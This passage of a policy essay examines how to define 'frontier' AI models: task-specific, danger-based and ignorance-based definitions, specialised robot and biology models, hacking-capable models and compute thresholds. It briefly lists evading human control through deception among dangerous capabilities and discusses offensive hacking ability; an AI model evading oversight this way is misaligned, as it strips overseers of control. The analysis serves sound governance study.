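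Tougher benchmarks also show that a general model can rank first at controlling robots and still do it poorly. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) tested three general models, and none completed any of the 25 tasks in its main set, which aims to represent realistic physical work. On 25 easier tasks, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 32% of the time.

Success rates also don't measure speed. In Jedlicki and colleagues' tests, the simulation paused for about 18 seconds while Astra chose each move, which the real world would not do. Kim and colleagues reduced the delay by having Astra give spoken-style instructions to a trained policy, which produced the movements. On a physical robot, folding a cloth then took 16 minutes instead of 31, with the same success rate of 55%. Across four tasks, Astra and the policy together succeeded 65% of the time, compared with about 51% for the policy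 alone.

### Is a leading robot policy a frontier model?

DM0.5 was a frontier model in September 2026 under the task-specific definition, at least for precise and long tasks. Its lower overall average does not matter, because this definition only requires a model to be the best at some task.

Definitions that require general ability do not clearly exclude robot policies. A good robot policy can pour, fold and stack, which is arguably "a wide variety of tasks". It may also be a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which set out the concept, included robotics among the abilities of such models and anticipated foundation models built for robots. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that developers were training some foundation models on robotics. *RoboColosseum* describes Octo, a policy that developers can adapt to robots with different sensors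 and ways of moving.

Besides variety, however, the Seoul wording requires a model to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A policy that produces only arm movements cannot write software or summarise a contract, so it matches GPT-6 Astra only if the comparison is limited to robot skills. The definition sets no such limit, and adding one would turn it into the task-specific notion. On the natural reading, a leading robot policy is state of the art in its field but is not a frontier model. "Frontier robot policy" would be a clearer label because it names the field in which the model leads.

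In one test, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of model by having a trained policy propose each movement and GPT-6 Astra correct it. This raised the success rate on their 20 sample tasks from 90% to 96.7%. A definition that covers systems as well as models, such as the Seoul one, could include this combination because Astra is part of it. The trained policy would remain a specialised component, although the system would perform worse without it.

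### Weather and protein models

The world's most accurate weather model would be easier to classify than a robot policy. It does one kind of job, so it would count as a frontier model under the task-specific definition but not under any definition that requires general ability.

Protein models are harder to classify because some are much broader than others. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, as a tool highly specialised for one biological task, and distinguishes such tools from large language models focused on biology. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes a broader class of "biological foundation models", trained on millions of measurements of DNA, proteins and single cells. Between them, these models predict protein structures, the effects of mutations and how cells respond to genetic changes.

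Like an adaptable robot policy, a biological foundation model is general within its field but specialised compared with a model that can also write code or plan a journey. Definitions that require "a wide variety of tasks" do not say how different the tasks must be, so a developer could argue either way. The more natural reading again excludes the biological model, because even great skill with proteins does not match the full range of abilities of a leading general model.

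General models also use these specialised models as tools. *AI for Biologists* describes assistants built on language models that take a request in plain language and run a multi-step analysis, calling on biological models as needed. A scientist using such an assistant gets the specialised model's ability without knowing how to operate it. Neither the general model's own benchmark scores nor a list of frontier models that omitted the biological model would reflect that ability.

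### Whether to exclude specialised models

Anderljung and colleagues leave dangerous specialised models, such as one that searches for more virulent pathogens, to targeted rules because the harm is intended, or at least foreseen. Their own proposals address the risk that a foundation model already built into many products turns out to have a dangerous ability nobody expected.

They think existing laws and regulators should already cover anyone who intentionally creates a dangerous specialised model, and that where the law is unclear, changing it would be "appropriate and urgent".

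A practical argument also supports excluding specialised models. If the best model in each field counted as a frontier model, the developer of a weather model could have to follow rules written for general-purpose systems, such as testing whether the model can evade human control. Maldonado warns that an overly broad definition imposes unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. The task-specific definition would do this on a large scale, because most fields have a best model and most of those models are harmless.

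The case for including specialised models starts from an experiment that Anderljung and colleagues themselves describe. Researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules possible. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Such a system would score close to zero on a general benchmark, so a regulator who ranked models by general ability would overlook it. However, these were only predictions, and somebody would still have to make the molecules.

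The experiment also weakens the argument that harm from specialised models is intended or foreseen. The system was a tool for finding medicines until somebody changed its goal to finding poisons. A rule against building models to design poisons could therefore fail to cover it. An effective targeted rule would have to cover models that people could easily repurpose in this way, including many with legitimate uses.

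Anderljung and colleagues' definition also treats similar dangers differently, because it makes an exception for foundation models that somebody could fine-tune to be dangerous in one field. A language model that a chemist could adapt to design toxins might count, while a small specialised model with the same ability would not. Biological foundation models are hard to classify, because it is debatable whether millions of protein and DNA sequences are "broad data".

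Governments can regulate a dangerous specialised model without settling what "frontier" means. The 2023 US executive order, for example, set a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Excluding specialised models from the frontier category is a sensible way to keep it coherent if targeted rules like this exist. Without such rules, exclusion leaves a regulatory gap, and the toxic-molecule experiment suggests that this gap matters.

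Calling the drug-discovery system a frontier model to fill the gap would change what the term measures. The system was worrying because of what it could find, and would have been nearly as worrying even if ten other systems had been better at it.

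## Frontier as possible danger

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Under this definition, a model's rank among its rivals matters only as evidence of what it might be able to do. They have in mind significant physical harm and the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale, through deliberate misuse or accident.

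"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, hacking with unprecedented skill, and evading human control through deception. It describes the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" as unclear, but counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. For example, a model that repeats easily found instructions for making a weapon adds little risk.

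"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities because many of the duties it proposes, such as assessing risks before training, apply before anyone knows what a model can do. In the paper's view, no model deployed by 2023 had capabilities this dangerous, so a definition limited to models that did would have covered nothing. The paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art foundation models could have them. Its category therefore started with much the same models as the relative definitions, but whether a model belongs later depends on how dangerous it could be, however it ranks against other models.

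### The argument for acting early

Their case for regulating models that are only possibly dangerous has four steps:

1. Some capabilities would allow harm so serious that remedies after the event would be inadequate.
2. These capabilities can appear in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them.
3. They are likeliest in models more capable than the ones researchers already understand.
4. Rules should therefore apply to such models before anyone has shown that a particular one is dangerous.

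### Harm that nobody can repair

Much of the law lets people act and makes them pay afterwards for any harm they cause. This works badly when the harm is too large to compensate, and worse when nobody can withdraw whatever caused it. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, users posted its parameters on several websites within a week.

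One objection is that the same capabilities help defenders, since a model that finds flaws in software also lets the software's owners fix them. Anderljung and colleagues accept that this kind of ability could eventually favour defence, and list the balance between attack and defence among their main uncertainties.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, giving them access so that they could secure their software. Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. By September, however, the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that less than 1% of the flaws found through the programme had a fix, and people still did most of the checking and repair. Even if defenders gain more than attackers in the long run, they may be exposed for months first. For hacking, at least, that delay gives some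 support to the case for early rules.

Another objection is that existing laws already cover dangerous uses in fields such as policing and critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues reply that such laws work on users a regulator can identify. Criminals and hostile governments are the most likely to misuse a dangerous model and the least likely to obey these laws.

### Whether capabilities appear suddenly

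As developers add computing power and data, a language model's average error at predicting text tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills have seemed to improve much more abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cite examples such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these jumps were a "mirage" created by the way researchers score the tests. If the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a completely correct answer is *p*^10. That chance is about 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 11% when *p* is 0.8 and 60% when *p* is 0.95. As *p* rose, scores would improve steadily on a test that gives credit for each digit, but would stay near zero and then leap on one that gives credit only for perfect answers.

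Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter. Similarly, a cyberattack that needs ten steps in a row would fail if any one of them failed. They also pointed out that a smooth measure helps with forecasting only if someone picks the right one beforehand. A wrong answer to a sum could be "nearly right" because it is numerically close or because the model made only one mistake in the working, and measures based on each could give different forecasts.

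Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's criticism weakens the idea that abilities appear suddenly. But the case for early regulation requires only that developers and regulators may fail to foresee a dangerous ability. This can happen even if the ability improves smoothly, when nobody has plotted its progress.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's account of how its open-weight model learned to hack. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training, the training that follows the initial learning from text. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be too generous, because the training included some security tasks, although most of it was general work in many fields.

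The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had seen on long hacking tasks.

These findings are compatible. A developer that tests a model throughout training can watch an ability grow, while outsiders see only finished models and may find a large gap in ability between one and the next. If so, the developer is best placed to give early warning, which is a reason to require testing during training as well as before release.

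### Whether the most advanced models are the likeliest to be dangerous

Researchers know more about models that many people have already used, so it is reasonable to think that unforeseen dangers will come from more capable ones. But general ability can be a poor guide to a particular danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with about 56% for K3. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the score rose from 33.3% to 81%. The two scales are not comparable, but anyone looking only at the coding result would have expected a minor upgrade.

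The older model, Kimi K3, had not seemed especially alarming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, which used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine to measure how far a model could get in building an attack. K3 scored higher than any previous open-weight model but far below the leading American ones.

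Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data and algorithms can produce a state-of-the-art model without extra computing power. They also expected the category of frontier models to change once dangerous models existed, because regulators could then identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even in models that were no longer state of the art. A category based on danger can therefore grow to include models well behind the most advanced ones, which a relative definition would exclude.

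### Acting before anyone has shown danger

Almost any capable model "could" be dangerous if the word means only that nobody has ruled it out. Anderljung and colleagues give no minimum probability. In one place they want to cover models if there is "good reason" to think they could be dangerous, and in another they want to exempt models with "no reasonable probability" of being dangerous. A model with a small but real chance of being dangerous might fit neither description.

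"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" concedes that any definition will probably cover too many models, and calls for clear exemptions to avoid overburdening small and academic developers. It also acknowledges that early regulation could slow useful innovation and concentrate power in the few companies with a licence. Regulators might also expand the list of dangerous capabilities too far over time.

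Part of their answer is to make the consequences depend on what an assessment finds. A model found to pose no severe risk would face no extra restrictions on its release. If the results were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely, perhaps for twelve months, after which the model could be cleared. A model with both dangerous and safe uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on users. If the developer could not confidently reduce a remaining severe risk, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

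Under this scheme, a model that "could" be dangerous faces an assessment rather than an immediate ban, so including a harmless model by mistake does less harm. Paying for an assessment is still a burden for a small company, but it is much easier to justify than a restriction on release.

### The circularity, and the alternative some of the authors preferred

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires someone to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply. The first duty they propose is a risk assessment, so a developer would need to do something like that assessment to find out whether it was required. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason not to assess its model's risks.

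Some of the co-authors preferred to define frontier AI development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities. One way to apply this definition would be to cover any model trained with more computing power than any deployed system. Because a developer knows its own plans, it could tell before training whether the rules applied, without forecasting danger.

This alternative no longer ties the rules directly to the harm they are meant to prevent. The rules would cover a company attempting something new and harmless, but might not cover one that set out to reproduce Claude Mythos Preview a year later. That company would not be attempting anything new, but its model could be just as useful to an attacker.

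Another option in the paper's appendix is to start from the most capable models that testing has shown to be safe. Any model expected to perform worse would be presumed safe too, and the rules would cover only models expected to perform better. Each time a more capable model was shown to be safe, the baseline would rise and more models would be exempt. But a model that looks weaker by most measures may use a better algorithm or dataset, so developers would have trouble predicting whether it would exceed the baseline. The information needed to decide might also be commercially sensitive.

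### Defining the frontier by ignorance

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a definition with an "epistemic" element, meaning one based on what regulators do not know. A model would count as frontier while its capabilities and risks were poorly understood, and would stop counting as one once regulators were familiar enough with them.

The comparison is with the Toxic Substances Control Act, an American law that prohibits making a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new. Listed chemicals aren't necessarily safe, but they are familiar, so regulators can deal with their hazards more precisely.

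Applied to AI, this approach would let a regulator treat unfamiliar risks separately from those it already knows how to measure and reduce. It would also adjust automatically as knowledge improved. However, it is hard to decide when a model is familiar enough. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a law would probably have to use a proxy for unknown capabilities, or give a regulator the power to classify models through a set procedure.

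Knowledge of an AI model also goes out of date more easily than knowledge of a listed chemical, whose properties stay the same. A model can gain abilities when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Even an unchanged model can behave unexpectedly. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that typing one odd string of letters made it malfunction. A regulator would therefore need a way to return a model to the frontier category. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light risk assessment about every three months, which would help.

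The ignorance-based and danger-based definitions differ most clearly on a model that is well understood and very dangerous, which would count as frontier only under the danger-based definition. Defining the frontier by ignorance is therefore safe only if other rules cover known dangers. Under the danger-based definition, understanding a model better removes it from the frontier only if the risk turns out to be low. A model could also stop being frontier because society had become better at defending itself, even if the model had not changed.

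### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest real example so far of a model that qualifies as frontier because of possible danger. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and initially restricted access to a group of more than forty companies. Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users gained access on the day of the announcement.

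It is less certain how dangerous the model was. In one of Anthropic's tests, which used an imitation of Firefox with some security features removed, the model gained full control in 72.4% of cases. Without the two most easily exploited bugs, the figure was below 5%. In an independent test, all eight open-source models tried could identify one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. However, employees of the firm Calif.io announced in May that they had used Mythos Preview to create an attack affecting Apple's M5 chips.

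These results would leave Mythos Preview's classification open to dispute if the definition required proof of danger. The word "could" leaves much less room for dispute, because even the more sceptical evidence leaves a serious possibility of harm. The doubts still matter for deciding how strict the restrictions should be. The result with the eight other models also matters for the baseline against which added risk is measured, since Mythos Preview added little risk from a flaw that freely available models could find anyway.

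Under the ignorance-based definition, Mythos Preview clearly belonged to the frontier in April. By December 2026, after many organisations had used the model for months, a regulator might have decided that it understood the model's hacking ability well enough to stop classifying the model as frontier, even though that ability would not have declined.

### The same model with and without safeguards

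In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. According to the company, the two share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards.

If the frontier label applies to models, it must cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or neither. If it applies to systems, it could cover only one, because an attacker whose requests Fable 5 reliably flagged would get help only from the weaker model.

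Anderljung and colleagues' approach supports treating models with and without safeguards against misuse alike. In their scheme, the rules apply to a model regardless of its safeguards, which then affect how the developer may release it. Users have repeatedly found ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the model could run it without them. The 2023 US executive order also counted models as dangerous even if developers supplied them with safeguards.

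The US government also treated the two models alike, at least briefly, despite Fable 5's filters. On 12 June it cited national security and barred anyone who was not a US national from using either model, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. At the end of the month Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions.

### Removing a capability during training

Moonshot changed the model itself. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, it removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut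 its hacking skills*, reports these scores from the company's test:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the increase in score over K3. The score rose by 47.7 points, and would have risen by 57.2 without the removal.

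Under a relative definition based on general ability, Kimi remained as much a frontier model as before. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Under a danger-based definition, removing a capability can take a model out of the category, which gives developers an incentive to remove it that relative definitions don't provide. But it is hard to argue that a model that still solves 81% of such tasks could not be dangerous. AISI also found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

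Moonshot defended Kimi by comparing it with models that were already available. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company said that Kimi was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument partly fits Anderljung and colleagues' baseline, since a model adds less risk if attackers can already get something better. The table also shows a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with a higher score.

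The comparison with closed models is weaker because their developers can watch for misuse, block users and improve the safeguards, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Applying the baseline one release at a time also lets each developer claim that its model adds little to the previous one, even as the capabilities available to attackers keep growing.

Publishing Kimi's weights makes the removal of hacking knowledge less secure, because other people can train the model further. The danger-based definition includes abilities that fine-tuning could add, so the released version's score isn't enough to determine whether Kimi is a frontier model. A better test would measure its hacking ability after a skilled team had tried to train the missing knowledge back in.

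## Training compute as a stand-in

Developers can't test a model's abilities before training it, but they know roughly how much computation the training will take. Lawmakers have used that number to pick out models that may need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models sets one of 10^26.

### Estimating training compute

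A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict what comes next, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The total is therefore roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count as active. If a model has 10^12 parameters but uses 4 × 10^10 of them at a time, *N* is the smaller number.

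A model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens has a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of the Californian one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the developer then uses distillation, training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The smaller model has 3 × 10^10 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a twentieth of the larger model's total and below both thresholds, although the smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability.

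A developer can check the formula against its hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of capacity, they need about 104 days to do 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Outsiders often lack the figures for either calculation. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the Californian threshold. To know which models are above a threshold, a regulator therefore has to get the numbers from developers.

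### The case for the proxy

Developers can easily measure and predict training compute because they choose the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts. Under a relative definition, they would instead have to guess their own model's benchmark score and their rivals' next releases.

More capable models also tend to use more training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) traces the legal use of compute thresholds to scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and its training compute, data and parameter count. The paper calls thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to sort models by potential risk.

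A large training run also shows that a developer has money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that can pay for such a run can probably pay for safety tests too, whereas most university groups would never train a model near the threshold.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

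Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold in July 2023. President Biden's executive order temporarily adopted the same number that October. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report to the government, and 10^26 applied until then.

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. By the end of that year, four models in Epoch AI's data had passed 10^25 FLOP and none had passed 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 5 × 10^25.

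The European threshold was therefore just below the leading models of its time, and the American one was above them all. Neither document includes a calculation linking its threshold to a level of danger. The tenfold difference probably has more to do with whether officials wanted to cover models already on the market or only the next generation.

California's legislature used the American threshold of 10^26 in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which also required a training cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill. The Biden administration used the threshold again in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month and trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

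### How many models are above each line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep training larger ones and the old ones remain above it. The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the total number of such models released by the end of each year, with a 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
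| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

They started from the total computing power available for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is an average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth and a historical trend of 6.3-fold growth, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. The intervals come from running the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth, the size of the largest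 model and the division among the rest.

Kumar and Manning checked the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell inside its 90% interval. This is weaker support than a test on new data would give, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many other models developers would train and how close in size they would be to the largest. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. It forecast 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

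The two median forecasts for the start of 2027 are close, at 24 and about 30 models. Epoch AI also gave a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, and an aggressive one, in which investment booms and spreads to more developers. The forecasts under these scenarios were about 10 and 80 models for the same date, a much wider range than Kumar and Manning's 12 to 38. For 2030, they were 61 and 528.

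The actual counts are uncertain too. Kumar and Manning reported about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25, which was already within the range forecast for the end of that year. But Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold, which would have brought the total to 55. On the list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and eight models have no numerical estimate. The list is too old to test either forecast for the end of 2026.

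None of these numbers is a count of the models that a law would cover. Epoch AI includes only "notable" models, which are, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. It also counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, though a law might count them as two. A law could also leave out models that the data include. Kumar and Manning point out that neither European nor American rules would apply to a model that its developer offered only in China.

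### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A regulator could set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far instead of using a fixed number. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold. In their example, the regulator finds the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. The rules then cover any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute.

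The rule classifies the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model differently depending on the date. At the end of 2023, the largest model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, well below the model's training compute. After Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model trained with the same compute would have fallen below it.

This keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals reaching as low as 6 and as high as 35. A tighter rule, covering models trained with at least about a third of the largest run's compute, would bring in 6 to 8 a year. Under the fixed European threshold, the differences between the median totals suggest that the number of new models per year rises from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028.

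Whether a steady number is desirable depends on the source of the risk. Kumar and Manning note that a relative threshold makes more sense if the risk depends on how a model compares with the largest ones, and a fixed threshold if it depends on the amount of compute itself.

The relative rule also lets one developer strongly influence everyone else's duties. Suppose most large models take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and one company uses 10^28. The threshold rises to 10^27, and its rivals' next models are exempt unless they reach that level too. If the company keeps its run secret, the regulator will set the threshold too low and may cover many more models than intended.

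### More ability from the same computation

The ability that a given amount of compute produces rises over a few years, because developers find better model designs, training methods and data. Both kinds of threshold are based on the assumption that it stays fairly stable.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Another group put the gain at about threefold a year, and Amodei guessed about fourfold. At threefold a year, a developer could match the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 FLOP after two. The model trained after two years would be below the European threshold, even though it would be as capable as the original, which was far above it.

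Much of this gain seems to come from data, which the compute formula measures only by quantity. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and text datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

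If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. That is slower than the other estimates, but the largest of these training runs took 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. Patel and Han think carefully selecting data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that their experiments on small models could not show.

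An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers could not have avoided coverage by using more efficient training methods. But they would have had to predict their models' performance, which a compute threshold is meant to make unnecessary. The final bill dropped the performance test and used the number of operations instead.

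As training becomes more efficient, smaller runs can produce the same abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. But the number of large models is also growing, and regulators can examine only so many, so they have a reason to raise it as well, and changing a single number cannot address both problems.

### Distillation and other kinds of reuse

Because of distillation, training compute may greatly understate the importance of the smaller model in the earlier example. That model took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but it learned from the outputs of a model that took twenty times as much.

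A regulator could also count the compute that the larger model used to write the training text. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter because, unlike in training, the parameters don't have to be adjusted afterwards. If the larger model wrote all 10^13 tokens, it used 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the compute used to train the smaller model. The combined total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still slightly below the European threshold.

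Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest that regulators adjust for the compute saved by reusing a trained model. They estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut the necessary compute by up to about tenfold. With the full adjustment, the smaller model would count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the Californian one. But tenfold is an upper limit, so developers could dispute how much adjustment applies. A developer that claimed a fivefold saving would put the model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, and would have no obligations under either.

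Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They warn that developers could deliberately use such methods to stay under a threshold. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a FLOP threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fit under it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

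### Reinforcement learning

Most of a language model's training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, can add a great deal of ability for relatively little compute.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their overall capability scores were 127 and 149 respectively, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is a bigger problem for a compute threshold because, according to Epoch AI, it was the new state of the art but took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

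The effect extends beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length, but the timing alone does not prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* separated pretraining gains from later training gains more directly, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted text equally well after pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining.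 Ivanov is unsure whether the same share holds for closed models.

A law can count compute used in training after pretraining, and the European threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount. Pistillo and Villalobos found the 2023 executive order unclear about whether this later training counted. If it didn't, a developer could have pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 1.35 × 10^25 and stayed below the order's 10^26 threshold, even though the total exceeded it. They recommended including fine-tuning whenever it exceeded 15% of the original compute, based on evidence that general performance improved measurably at about that level.

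Counting every stage of training corrects the total, but models with the same total can still differ in ability, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more ability than a FLOP of pretraining. This difference should shrink as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's low total to the huge returns OpenAI got from expanding later training, which had been a small part of the budget. It expected OpenAI to go back to increasing compute for future versions, including GPT-6.

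### Computation spent on answers

A model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning or trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. This computation happens after training, so it does not count towards a training-compute threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation on an answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. On that estimate, the distilled model, trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, could perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

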